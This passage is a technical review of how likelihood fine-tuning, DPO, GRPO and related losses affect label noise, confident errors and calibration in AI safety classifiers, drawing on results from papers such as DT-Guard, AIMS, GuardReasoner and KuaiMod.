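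This rate applies only to uncertain cases, not to WildGuardMix as a whole. Ferrao and colleagues chose prompts to which a set of small classifiers gave a probability of harm between 35% and 65%, which makes them nearly the opposite of confident errors. The students also disagreed among themselves fairly often, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect). Replacing the original labels with theirs, with no other changes, raised the average F1 of a distilled classifier from 0.800 to 0.811, so the new labels are probably slightly better.

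In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) gathered public and private data on toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every item again, with explanations, and audited samples of its proposals by hand. Gemini disagreed with 20.9% of 48,218 text labels and 20.3% of 17,004 image labels. Among the text labels, 9,738 changed from "Failed" (a violation) to "Passed", and only 341 changed the other way. If the published counts for the final dataset include these changes, almost a third of the original "Failed" text labels were changed to "Passed".

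Avinash and colleagues blame annotation by keyword. A classifier trained on data that marks text as a violation because of a single word learns to do the same, which may explain some confident false alarms. The teacher model can also be wrong, and its judgments reflect one policy among several. But its changes are in the direction that matters for harmless prompts with alarming words.

When a classifier confidently disagrees with a label, the probability that the label is wrong depends on how common each kind of error is. Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong, that the classifier is confidently wrong on 2% of prompts and confidently right on the rest, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The classifier then confidently contradicts a wrong label on 4.9% of prompts and a right label on 1.9%. About 72% of its confident disagreements are therefore label errors, and a robust loss would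 do more good than harm. If people check the labels and reduce their error rate to 0.5%, the share falls to about 20%, and the same loss would mostly block corrections to the classifier. The choice of loss should depend on label quality, which a developer can estimate by having people check a sample of the confident disagreements.

### Random and systematic mistakes

The guarantee for symmetric losses assumes that labeling mistakes are random, but mistakes in keyword-based labels are systematic. On prompts containing a particular word, most of the "unsafe" labels may be mistakes even if only 5% of all labels are. If the model responds mainly to that word, training with a symmetric loss fits the majority label for those prompts and makes the model more confident in the wrong verdict.

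Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how much more damage systematic labelling mistakes do than random ones. They fine-tuned Laya, a model that selects one of several options for a message, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model had written and labelled all 2,818 training messages. They replaced some of the labels with either a random wrong option or the wrong option that models trained on clean labels scored highest. They tested on 1,065 messages with unaltered labels.

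| Training labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10% random mistakes | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20% random mistakes | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40% random mistakes | 78.1% | −24.3 points |
| 20% systematic mistakes | 79.4% | −7.2 points |

Systematic labeling mistakes lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice the 3.4 points lost to random mistakes at the same rate. With 20% systematic mistakes, 10.0% of all test decisions went from right to wrong and 2.6% went from wrong to right. Each result with noisy labels comes from a single run on synthetic data, and Laya is not a safety classifier. The systematic condition also combines two changes, because its wrong labels are concentrated on one option and that option is plausible. A guard with two verdicts has only one wrong option for each prompt, so the closest equivalent would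 be mistakes concentrated on one kind of prompt.

Noise made the model less confident in all four runs. Part of this drop may come from Laya's training procedure, which adjusts confidence on a slice of the same noisy data. But it also fits how cross-entropy works, since contradictory labels on similar examples pull the predicted probability toward the middle. Random labeling mistakes are therefore unlikely to produce a verdict at 99.9% confidence. Such high confidence suggests that the labels on similar training prompts nearly all agreed, whether or not they were correct.

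Khan and Misri also checked how much of the model's remaining error came from bad test labels. A language model from another family gave a different label for 3.5% of the test items. Laya, trained on clean data, got 39.9% of those items wrong and 12.2% of the others. Even so, the disputed items accounted for only 15 of its 140 mistakes on average. For the rest, the other language model's label matched the test label. Where labels are this clean, a method that discounts labels whenever the model disagrees with them will mostly preserve the model's own errors.

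### Wrong preference pairs

Preference data have the same problem. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, cite estimates that 20 to 40% of the pairs in current preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. Their method estimates, for each pair, the probability that its label is right. Let $\eta$ be the reliability of the annotator and $p$ the probability that the model itself gives to the recorded preference. By Bayes' rule, the label is right with probability

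$$w=\frac{\eta\,p}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

RE-PO then trains on both orders of the pair, giving the recorded order a weight of $w$ and the reverse $1-w$. It also updates each annotator's reliability to match the average $w$ of that person's labels.

Combined with DPO, the method raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral 7B from 28.5% to 35.5% and that of Llama 3 8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. It also improved the results of three other preference losses, although plain label smoothing sometimes did better. On data from 227 human annotators, Llama 3's win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. In a test with artificial noise, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. The win rates measure chat quality, and Cao and colleagues did not report how many wrongly ranked pairs flipped.

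They describe training as reversing direction on a pair when $w$ is close to zero. The algebra gives a milder result. For DPO, $p=\sigma(\beta[m-m_{\text{ref}}])$ and the push on the margin is

$$\beta\,(w-p)=\beta\,\frac{(2\eta-1)\,p(1-p)}{\eta\,p+(1-\eta)(1-p)}$$

This is positive whenever the annotator is right more than half the time, so RE-PO almost stops pushing on a suspicious pair without reversing direction. At $\eta=0.9$ and $p=0.001$, the push is $0.008\,\beta$, compared with $0.999\,\beta$ under plain DPO.

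Under DPO every pair starts at $p=0.5$, including confident errors, so RE-PO at first cuts the push on all pairs equally, from $0.5\,\beta$ to $0.4\,\beta$. It begins to suppress an error only if training on other examples makes that error worse. In the example with 990 similar harmful prompts, plain DPO could lower the errors' margins by 46 nats at $\beta=0.1$. By that point, RE-PO would have reduced the push on them to $0.07\,\beta$.

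SimPO has no reference model, so $p$ depends directly on the verdict margin. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, RE-PO would give the correct label on the 99.9% error a probability of about 3 in a million of being right. It would therefore suppress that label from the first step, which would remove SimPO's large initial push.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, because it would then treat wrong labels as likely correct and right ones as likely wrong. They saw no sign of this with the instruction-tuned chat models they used. A guard that is confidently wrong on one kind of prompt has the same problem there, even if it is reliable elsewhere. Using a separate reliability for each annotator can avoid this. If people have checked the labels on a set of confident errors, a developer can assign those labels to a separate annotator and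 fix that annotator's reliability at 1. Then $w=1$ for every checked pair, whatever the model predicts, and the preference loss returns to full strength on those pairs alone.

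## Experiments that train on the same data with different losses

The cleanest way to compare two losses is to train two copies of one model on the same examples. Two studies from 2026 did this with likelihood fine-tuning and DPO and got opposite results. On legal answers of several sentences, DPO corrected most of the wrong rankings in one test, while likelihood fine-tuning corrected almost none. On questions with a few fixed answers, which are much closer to safety verdicts than the legal answers are, likelihood fine-tuning corrected slightly more errors than DPO and left far fewer confident errors.

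### Ranking legal answers

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge answers to legal questions. Each item has a question, retrieved passages and two answers. The better answer is the one the passages support, or a refusal if the passages lack the evidence. The model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the higher log-probability.

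They trained Ministral-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 2,540 such pairs. The DPO run used both answers, and the likelihood run used only the better one. The learning rate, batch size and number of epochs were the same. This table gives the share of test pairs that each model ranked correctly:

| Test set | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| General documents, 373 pairs | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
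| Legal questions, 156 pairs | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

On the legal test, the number of wrongly ranked pairs was 68 before training, 65 after likelihood fine-tuning and 13 after DPO. DPO therefore corrected at least 55 of the 68, and more if it also made some correct rankings wrong. None of these pairs were in the training data.

Franzone and colleagues attribute the gap to a weakness that Hong and colleagues had observed. The likelihood loss does not stop the log-probability of a similar but worse answer from rising along with that of the better one, whereas DPO trains the difference between the two log-probabilities.

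The test also measures that difference, so DPO was trained on the test's measure and likelihood fine-tuning was not. Franzone and colleagues did not check whether the DPO model also writes better legal answers. This objection matters less for a safety classifier, because the difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts determines its output. But the explanation for DPO's lead doesn't apply to a classifier either. With only two labels, raising the probability of the right one lowers the probability of the wrong one, so both losses train the difference.

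The training setup may also have put the likelihood run at a disadvantage. Its loss, as Franzone and colleagues write it, averages over the tokens of both the prompt and the answer. If a 90-token answer follows a 900-token prompt, about nine tenths of the terms in that average reward the model for predicting legal passages. Training also cut inputs at 1,024 tokens by default, while the tests allowed at least 4,096. If the cut removed the end of an input, some examples lost part or all of the answer the model was supposed to learn. A fairer comparison would train the likelihood run on the answer tokens alone, with room for the whole input, and the true gap is probably smaller than 33 points.

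### Why so many rankings flipped

Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO corrected the ranking of fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs it trained on. In this experiment, it corrected at least 81% of the wrongly ranked legal pairs and at least 37% of the general ones, none of which the model had seen before.

Answer length probably explains much of the difference. In the original legal data, refusals had about 11 tokens and the competing answers about 100. If each token lowers the log-probability by half a nat, the longer answer starts about 45 nats below the refusal. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's gradient on such a pair is almost zero by the time the ranking flips.

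To remove this imbalance, Franzone and colleagues had a language model rewrite the short answers as two or three sentences. When they trained with DPO on the original legal pairs alone, accuracy on a legal test of 280 pairs rose from 59.3% to 61.9%. With the rewritten pairs, it rose to 81.8%. Both runs used the same loss and questions, so the 20-point difference came from the wording of the answers.

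However, the rewriting gave the answers a common style. When the passages contained the answer to a question, the language model was told to ignore them and replace the rejected refusal with a confident reply from general knowledge. When they did not, it replaced the preferred short refusal with a longer, more polite one. The test pairs were rewritten in the same way, and these two groups make up 138 of the 156 pairs in the comparison with likelihood fine-tuning. A model could rank many of them correctly by recognising the style of the rewrites, without checking any passage.

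Errors that share a template are easy to correct together, because an update on one carries over to the rest. Chen and colleagues took their pairs from human judgments of ordinary chatbot conversations, where the rejected responses have much less in common. Confident false alarms caused by one trigger word have that word in common, but they share it with correct alarms, so the legal result is a poor guide to how easily DPO would fix them.

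The choice of $\beta$ seems to matter less. Franzone and colleagues tried four values between 0.01 and 0.2 on the original, unbalanced mixture, and accuracy on the general documents stayed between 70.1% and 73.7%. Accuracy reached 69.8% after a single epoch, so short training can't be the whole reason for the low flip rate in 2024 either.

DPO left some rankings wrong. When the better answer was the more complete one, the model still ranked only 50% of general-answer pairs and 44.7% of summary pairs correctly. Franzone and colleagues read 40 of the remaining errors and found that in 55% of them the model gave a higher log-probability to the shorter, less complete answer. They attribute this to the training mixture, in which pairs about refusal outnumbered pairs about completeness by 25 to 1. The summed log-probability also favours short answers, which may contribute to these errors.

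One of their tests, which is close to a safety verdict, has 500 yes/no questions about US housing law, each with the relevant statute. Before training, Ministral-8B answered "Yes" almost every time. It was right on every question whose answer was yes and on 0.3% of those whose answer was no. After DPO on the other datasets, its accuracy fell to 60.7% on the first group and rose to 74.2% on the second, which raised the average of the two from 50.2% to 67.4%. A different cutoff might have achieved some of this gain without training. There was also no likelihood run on these questions, so the test can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

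### Fixed answers and their confidence

*Know When You're Wrong* addresses the question more directly, because it reports confidence as well as accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on examples from the same pool of 35,000: likelihood fine-tuning, DPO, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average reward. Four of their tasks have fixed answers. On the others, most DPO pairs used an empty string as the rejected output, which teaches a model little about its own mistakes.

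For each trained model, they sorted the test answers by confidence into ten equal groups and reported each group's accuracy and mean confidence. The table below combines those figures. The first number in each cell is the percentage of all answers that were wrong. The second is the percentage of all answers that were wrong and in a group whose mean confidence rounds to 100.0%.

| Task | Before training | SFT | DPO | GRPO |
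|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes/no questions about a passage | 15.6% / 11.0% | 10.7% / 0% | 10.8% / 6.6% | 12.3% / 8.3% |
| AG News, four topics | 14.4% / 9.7% | 9.6% / 0% | 10.5% / 6.5% | 11.2% / 7.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, five options | 21.8% / 11.0% | 16.5% / 0% | 18.2% / 12.7% | 19.8% / 14.7% |
| HellaSwag, four endings to a text | 20.4% / 10.2% | 8.7% / 0% | 10.7% / 5.9% | 14.6% / 9.7% |

Likelihood fine-tuning made the fewest confident errors on all four tasks. Where it made none, the reason was a general drop in confidence, since none of its groups averaged above 99.8%. A threshold of 90% is fairer to the other methods. On BoolQ, wrong answers in groups that averaged above 90% confidence made up 15.5% of all answers before training, 2.4% after likelihood fine-tuning, 10.8% after DPO and 12.3% after GRPO. The DPO model had more than four times as many of these errors as the likelihood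 model, although the two were almost equally accurate on this task.

The researchers sorted each model's answers by that model's own confidence, so a group may contain different questions for different models. A wrong answer in DPO's most confident group may have been a hesitant error before training, or even a correct answer. The HellaSwag totals still show the minimum share of near-certain errors that likelihood fine-tuning corrected. Before training, near-certain errors made up 10.2% of all answers. After likelihood fine-tuning, errors of every kind made up only 8.7%. Even if all the remaining errors had started out near-certain, the training must have corrected at least 15% of the near-certain ones. The real share is probably well above that. On the other three tasks, the same calculation gives a minimum of 3% or less, and for DPO it gives no minimum on HellaSwag.

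This is direct evidence that likelihood fine-tuning can correct near-certain errors, including on questions outside the training data. But most of the drop in confident errors came from the model becoming less confident while still getting many of the same kinds of questions wrong. On BoolQ, confident errors fell by 13 percentage points and total errors by only 5. In the least confident tenth of each model's BoolQ answers, the likelihood and DPO models were both right 58.1% of the time, but the likelihood model's mean confidence was 60.7% and the DPO model's was 96.9%. Cross-entropy would produce the likelihood model's close match between confidence and accuracy on questions that a model can't tell apart.

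Two summary measures across all seven tasks show the same pattern. Expected calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034 with likelihood fine-tuning, to 0.117 with DPO and to 0.135 with GRPO. The researchers attribute the smaller improvements from DPO and GRPO to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and a confidence that stayed near 100%. The second measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Likelihood fine-tuning raised it from 0.806 to 0.879, GRPO left it almost unchanged at 0.809, and DPO lowered it to 0.785.

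The error rate among the most confident answers may matter most to an operator. On BoolQ, 0.3% of the original model's most confident tenth of answers were wrong. After DPO it was 4.9%, and accuracy hardly varied across the seven most confident groups. Such a model's confidence would give an operator little help in deciding which verdicts to send to a human reviewer. DPO keeps widening the margin on pairs that are already correct, and at $\beta=0.05$ even a modest majority in the data becomes a very large one in the model.

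The comparison was not quite even, because DPO ran at half the learning rate and used 16 pairs per step, while likelihood fine-tuning used 32 examples. Over 1,600 steps, likelihood fine-tuning made about one and a half passes through the data, and DPO covered less than three quarters of it. With more training, DPO might have corrected more errors, but it would probably have raised confidence further.

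Choosing rejected labels at random also put DPO at a disadvantage. With five options, a random wrong label matches the model's confident error only a quarter of the time, so most DPO pairs for such errors lower the probability of an option that was already unlikely. This problem does not arise with two options. On BoolQ, which has two, DPO's accuracy was only 0.2 points below that of likelihood fine-tuning, compared with 0.9 to 2.0 points on the other three tasks. The small gap matches the algebraic prediction for two-way verdicts, where the losses differ only in how they weight examples.

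### A guard that explains its verdicts

Kazemi Rad, Nghiem and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Input Guardrails*, tested preference losses on actual guards. They trained four chat models to read a user's message, write a short explanation and then classify the message as an attack or not. The attacks included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) and requests for help with fraud and other crimes. The training set had only 400 messages, half of them attacks, and the test set had about 6,800.

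The researchers first applied likelihood fine-tuning to all four models, using explanations they had corrected by hand. They then trained one copy of each model further with DPO and another with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a preference loss that needs only single outputs marked as good or bad. Likelihood fine-tuning produced most of the improvement on every model, in the best case more than quadrupling the share of attacks caught. DPO and KTO added a little more. KTO did slightly better than DPO on three of the four models, but its training also ran two to four times as long.

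Much of the first stage's gain may have come from learning the task format. Before training, 16.8% of the answers from Llama 3 8B did not follow the required format, and sometimes the model replied to the message it was supposed to judge. After likelihood fine-tuning and DPO, 0.3% of its answers were invalid. It caught 93.3% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.8% of harmless messages.

That still leaves more than 200 missed attacks in the test set, and Kazemi Rad and colleagues do not report how confident the model was about them. They also did not continue likelihood fine-tuning on a third copy of the model, so the extra training could account for the small gain from the preference stage. They suspect that DPO and KTO needed more rejected responses, or more varied ones, than the three they had written for each message. Some of these reached the wrong verdict, but others reached the right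 one through flawed reasoning or left out required fields. When both responses in a pair end in the same verdict, DPO mainly teaches the model which explanation to write.

The harmless messages were also easy. A language model had written them as everyday customer queries, clearly different from the attacks, so the test gives little evidence about false alarms on innocent questions that sound alarming. Even so, the overall false alarm rate of the KTO version of Llama 3 rose from 0.1% to 1.6%, though likelihood fine-tuning came first and may have caused part of the rise. The KTO version flagged messages from customers who mentioned a disability and asked for help with their account, which the untrained model had judged correctly. Kazemi Rad and colleagues think this may be because the messages resemble jailbreaks that open by describing a persona.

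### Lowering the wrong answer

Supporters of preference losses often point to a term that likelihood fine-tuning lacks, which lowers the probability of the rejected response. The DPO gradient is the sum of two equally weighted parts, one that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and one that lowers that of the rejected response. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the second part by switching it off in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*.

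They trained two chat models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, on a standard preference dataset. In one experiment, they left out the lowering part from the start and stopped early in training. In another, they started from a late DPO checkpoint and continued with the lowering part alone. Both changes reduced the models' win rates compared with ordinary DPO, so each part contributes something, at least to chat quality.

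Wang and colleagues split the DPO gradient into a part that raises the probability of preferred responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. At earlier checkpoints, they measured whether each part moved the model toward or away from the responses it gives when fully trained. On new prompts from the training distribution, the raising part contributed most of the movement toward those responses throughout training. On prompts from a different dataset, the raising part contributed more at first and the lowering part contributed more later. They then built a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from raising to lowering. Across several schedules, it raised the win rate of Qwen3-1.7B from 72.1% to between 83.6% and 87.9%, and that of Llama 3 8B from 67.1% to between 69.5% and 77.5%.

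These gains are large, but they concern long responses. On a two-way verdict the lowering part behaves quite differently. Write $p$ for the probability of the correct verdict. The contributions of the two parts to the push on the margin, before DPO's common weight, are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\log p(\text{correct}\mid x)=1-p,\qquad -\frac{\partial}{\partial m}\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)=p$$

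The shares of the gradient that come from raising the correct verdict's log-probability and from lowering the wrong verdict's always add up to 1. When the model gives the wrong verdict 99.9% probability, the correct verdict has $p=0.001$, so the raising part supplies 99.9% of the gradient and the lowering part 0.1%. The lowering part is this small because the log-probability of a near-certain verdict is almost flat. Training with the lowering part alone would barely correct such an error at first, and dropping it would hardly change the first steps. The lowering part becomes the larger of the two only after the verdict flips. If DPO flips more of the confidently wrong verdicts than likelihood fine-tuning in some experiment, the lowering part can't be the reason.

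The unlikelihood loss, another way to make a wrong output less likely, does have a strong gradient on confident errors. For an unwanted token, the loss is $-\log(1-p_{\text{token}})$, and its gradient on that token's logit equals $p_{\text{token}}$. The loss also doesn't need preference pairs. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, used it to suppress wrong solutions that a model gave high probability, while training the model with ordinary cross-entropy on correct solutions that it gave low probability.

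They tested the two components on a pair of Qwen2.5-Math models, with 50,000 correct solutions in each run. The table gives the average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions the model finds most probable | 18.1% | 30.4% |
| Randomly chosen solutions | 20.2% | 35.7% |
| Correct solutions the model finds improbable | 26.2% | 38.8% |
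| The same, with confident wrong solutions suppressed | 25.6% | 37.0% |

Cross-entropy worked best on correct solutions that the model considered unlikely, which is the useful finding for a developer with a list of confident errors. Choosing these solutions made a clear difference with no change to the loss. Also suppressing confident errors lowered accuracy slightly. After further reinforcement learning, accuracy was about the same with and without suppression, at 29.0% and 28.4% for the smaller model and 41.3% in both cases for the larger.

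The solutions were only moderately improbable, though. The selection for the smaller model centred on a perplexity of 2.5, or a typical token probability of 40%, far above the 0.1% that a confidently wrong model gives the correct verdict. In preliminary tests, Mu and colleagues found that solutions with very high perplexity were harder to learn from. Their method also favoured long solutions, but long solutions with low perplexity helped much less, so length alone does not explain the gain.

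They gave the unlikelihood loss a weight of only 0.0001. With weights of 0.0003 and 0.0005, the smaller model did worse on both competition sets they used for tuning. They argue that the gradient explodes on confident errors because the formula for every other token contains the factor $p_{\text{token}}/(1-p_{\text{token}})$, which is 99 when the wrong token has a probability of 99%. But that factor multiplies the probabilities of the other tokens, which add up to only $1-p_{\text{token}}$, so their gradients add up to $p_{\text{token}}$, which never exceeds 1.

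A more likely cause of the damage is that a wrong solution consists mostly of sensible steps, and the loss suppresses all of its tokens alike. A one-token verdict avoids this problem because it has no intermediate steps. With only two labels, however, $1-p(\text{wrong})$ equals $p(\text{correct})$, so the unlikelihood loss on the wrong verdict is the same function as cross-entropy on the right one.

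## Safety classifiers trained first by likelihood and then by preference

Developers of guard models usually fine-tune one model on labelled data, run DPO on examples that are still difficult for it, and report a score after each stage. They seldom train two copies on the same examples to compare the losses. The score usually rises after DPO, which shows that the fine-tuned model had room to improve. The preference loss may not be responsible for the gain, because the second stage also uses different examples, a different learning rate and additional updates.

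The papers on DT-Guard, AIMS, GuardReasoner, GuardTrace-VL and Kuaishou's moderation model do not report the control that would settle the question, which is a copy of the model that continues likelihood fine-tuning on the right answers from the same preference pairs. They do describe which errors were used in each training stage, and few of those errors were confident.

### Sorting errors by three attempts

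Ant Group built DT-Guard on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained it on 811,897 prompts and responses. After a first round of fine-tuning, the developers sampled three outputs for each training example. They skipped examples that the model got right every time. They put examples it got wrong every time into a second round of likelihood fine-tuning, with a rationale leading to the right label. For examples it got wrong once or twice, they built DPO pairs from the model's own correct and incorrect outputs.

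*DT-Guard* gives a practical reason for this division. If the model never gets an example right, none of its own outputs can serve as the chosen answer. The paper also argues that DPO suits a model that can reach the right answer but does so inconsistently, while a model that fails persistently needs to be taught the missing steps.

That doesn't rule out using DPO on persistent failures. GLM-5.1, another model, had already written rationales for the training data. The developers could have paired those rationales with DT-Guard's own wrong outputs, but they do not report trying it.

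Using three attempts also only roughly separates confident errors from hesitant ones. If each attempt gives the right label with probability $p$, all three fail with probability $(1-p)^3$. An error at 99.9% confidence therefore goes to fine-tuning 99.7% of the time, compared with 73% for an error at 90% confidence and 22% for one at 60%. As a result, the DPO group contained almost no near-certain errors, while the fine-tuning group contained both near-certain errors and milder ones.

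The average F1 scores after the three stages (0.860, 0.864 and 0.878) hide large movements on individual sets of prompts:

| Prompt benchmark | After first fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on persistent failures | After DPO on unstable examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.929 |
| ToxicChat | 0.723 | 0.660 | 0.697 |
| Sorry-Bench | 0.702 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| S-Eval | 0.842 | 0.901 | 0.943 |
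| Average of all ten | 0.859 | 0.865 | 0.886 |

Fine-tuning on persistent failures changed F1 on individual benchmarks by much more than its average gain. It raised F1 by 11.6 points on Sorry-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, and lowered it by 6.9 points on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. A general shift toward answering "unsafe" would produce this pattern, but F1 scores alone are not enough to confirm that shift.

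DPO then recovered most of the loss on XSTest and more than half of the loss on ToxicChat. These two recoveries make up nearly half of DPO's total gain on prompts, so some of that gain only reversed losses from the previous stage. It is unclear how much DPO would have gained if it had been applied directly after the first round.

The average gain was thus larger on errors that the model already avoided some of the time. The developers do not report how many persistent failures each stage corrected. Some of those failures may have been label errors, since a model that contradicts a label three times out of three is sometimes right.

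### Adding wrong answers to the same right ones

Ferrao and colleagues come closer to testing the preference loss itself with AIMS, a dataset they had students label. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to write one sentence about what the user wants and then a verdict. In the fine-tuning stage, the target was a student's description of the intent followed by the student's label.

For DPO, they needed wrong answers that the model itself was likely to give. They sampled ten outputs for each prompt from the fine-tuned model and kept only the descriptions of intent. They then gave each description back to the model and took its most probable verdict, to exclude verdicts that were wrong only because of random sampling.

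Label-error DPO used descriptions that led to a wrong verdict as rejected answers. A variant, intent-faithfulness DPO, used descriptions that led to the right verdict but that a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, judged to misrepresent the user's goal. Both used the student's annotation as the chosen answer, so even a prompt that the model never got right could form a pair.

The fine-tuned model had already trained on those annotations, so label-error DPO supplied no new right answers. It added the rejected answers, concentrated training on prompts that had produced errors, and trained for three more epochs. If contrast with a wrong answer matters a great deal, the effect should be visible in the results of label-error DPO.

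Label-error DPO raised average F1 on five outside benchmarks only slightly, from 0.792 after fine-tuning to a mean of 0.795 across ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The researchers repeated the sampling ten times, trained a model on each set of candidates and reported the one with the best validation score, which averaged 0.812 on the outside benchmarks. Intent-faithfulness DPO reached 0.809 in its selected run but averaged 0.786, slightly below fine-tuning alone.

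If ten scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.795 and a standard deviation of 0.010, the best of them will be about 0.810 on average. Choosing the best run could therefore explain nearly all of the gain. A developer may reasonably train ten models and keep the best, but a fair comparison would give likelihood fine-tuning ten runs too. The researchers tried six learning rates for that method but report no repeated runs.

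The selected DPO model's F1 rose from 0.664 to 0.733 on ToxicChat but fell from 0.908 to 0.884 on XSTest.

Other changes to the training helped more. The same Llama model reached an average F1 of 0.820 without a preference loss when the researchers fine-tuned it on reasoning that a larger model had written for the AIMS prompts. GRPO reached 0.836 when it rewarded both the right verdict and an accurate description of intent. These are also the best results of several configurations, but they suggest that the content of the training answers matters at least as much as pairing them with rejected answers.

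The study also provides little evidence about confident errors, because the researchers picked prompts on which a separate group of small classifiers was uncertain. Llama may still have been confident on some of those prompts.

### Which errors the later training recovered

Ferrao and colleagues also examined individual errors of the fine-tuned model on three test sets. They counted an error as recovered if label-error DPO, intent-faithfulness DPO or GRPO gave the right verdict:

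| Test set | Errors after fine-tuning | Recovered by at least one method | Recovered by none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS validation | 61 | 66% | 34% |
| WildGuardTest | 205 | 69% | 31% |
| ToxicChat | 252 | 73% | 27% |

Most errors on the first two sets were harmful prompts that the model labelled safe. Its description of the intent often repeated the prompt's cover story. One prompt asked a fictional chemistry professor to describe a substance resembling a known poison, and the fine-tuned model described the prompt as a request about a hypothetical substance. The label-error DPO model mentioned the resemblance to the poison and labelled the prompt harmful. DPO corrected more errors of this kind, perhaps because the rejected answers in its training data included many such descriptions.

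GRPO did better on harmless prompts with alarming words. On ToxicChat, slightly more than half of the errors were false alarms, and GRPO corrected 71 of them. In some of these, the fine-tuned model had described the request correctly but still labelled it harmful. For example, both models described the prompt "Impersonate a data scientist" in those words, but the fine-tuned model labelled it harmful and the GRPO model labelled it safe.

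An error like this lies in the verdict alone, where a preference loss has no special advantage over cross-entropy.

The recovery rates make DPO look more effective than it was, because they leave out new errors. Between them, the two DPO variants recovered about 120 of the 205 errors on WildGuardTest. F1 on that test was 0.856 before DPO, 0.856 after label-error DPO and 0.851 after intent-faithfulness DPO, so each variant must have introduced about as many errors as it removed. Many of the recovered errors were probably close to the decision boundary, where another fine-tuning run with a different random seed might also have corrected them.

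Some errors remained under every method. For example, every model flagged a harmless request for "hot truth or dare tasks". In another prompt, a civil engineer asks how to destroy a large old structure in a simulation. WildGuardTest labels this prompt harmful, but every model called it safe. Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these labels are disputable. They do not report the models' confidence, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors were the most confident ones.

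### Hard examples with at least one right answer

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a selection rule like DT-Guard's a year earlier, in *GuardReasoner*. They fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on about 127,000 examples with rationales written by GPT-4o, then sampled several outputs for each example. An example counted as hard only if its outputs included both right and wrong verdicts, which again left out examples that the model always got wrong. They gave more weight to examples with more wrong outputs, but the weights ranged only from 0.8 to 1.2.

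To widen the selection, they fine-tuned three more models on parts of the data and added the hard examples those models found. An example that the main model always got wrong could now enter if one of the others got it right at least once. Average F1 over three tasks rose slightly with each step:

| Model size | After fine-tuning | DPO on its own hard examples | DPO with the other models' examples added |
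|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 81.01 | 81.53 | 81.98 |
| 3B | 81.94 | 82.15 | 82.61 |
| 8B | 83.34 | 83.59 | 84.04 |

Adding the other models' examples helped the 3B and 8B models more than the first DPO step did. This fits the idea that pairs from persistent failures are valuable, but the larger selection also contained more pairs and more varied text. On the 1B model, DPO with the larger selection lowered F1 on harmful prompts from 78.57 to 77.18. The model's average still rose because it became better at recognising when a chatbot had refused a request.

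The DPO stage also included the likelihood loss, with a weight of 2, to keep the model from collapsing. At the $\beta$ of 0.01 that Liu and colleagues used, the DPO loss's gradient with respect to the chosen output's log-probability starts at a magnitude of 0.005. The likelihood term's gradient has a magnitude of 2 if the loss sums over tokens, as they write it, or about 0.008 if training averages over the 260 tokens of an average output from the 8B model. So the likelihood term initially did more than DPO to raise the probability of right answers, and the 0.7-point gain at 8B came from both losses combined.

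Label errors may also matter more here than the second stage does. Liu and colleagues had three people re-label a sample of the test items that the model had got wrong. With the corrected labels, the 8B model's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92. The higher score overstates the model's accuracy, because the annotators saw its predictions and explanations and checked only items where a correction could raise its score. Even so, many of its apparent errors may have been correct verdicts that were marked wrong because the labels were bad.

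### Daily corrections at Kuaishou

The largest gain from a DPO stage was at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. In *VLM as Policy*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe KuaiMod, a 7-billion-parameter model that reads a video's frames, text and user comments, writes an analysis, and assigns a type of violation or none. After fine-tuning the model, they sampled several outputs for each training video and paired right ones with wrong ones. They also made pairs from the analyses in the training data, which a larger in-house model had written. Where reviewers had corrected a faulty analysis, they used the corrected version as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

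On a test of 1,000 videos, the full model was right about 92.4% of them. A version without the DPO stage was right about 87.4%. The published rates imply the following counts of errors:

| Error | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless video flagged, of 578 | 45 | 11 |
| Violation missed, of 422 | 81 | 65 |
| Total | 126 | 76 |

DPO removed three quarters of the false alarms but only a fifth of the missed violations. A different cutoff could not have reduced both, since it would trade one kind of error for the other. KuaiMod writes long analyses, so its rejected answers contained information that the right answers lacked. However, the reviewers' corrections also contained such information, and the version without DPO had fewer updates. Lu and colleagues do not report results for further fine-tuning on the same corrected analyses.

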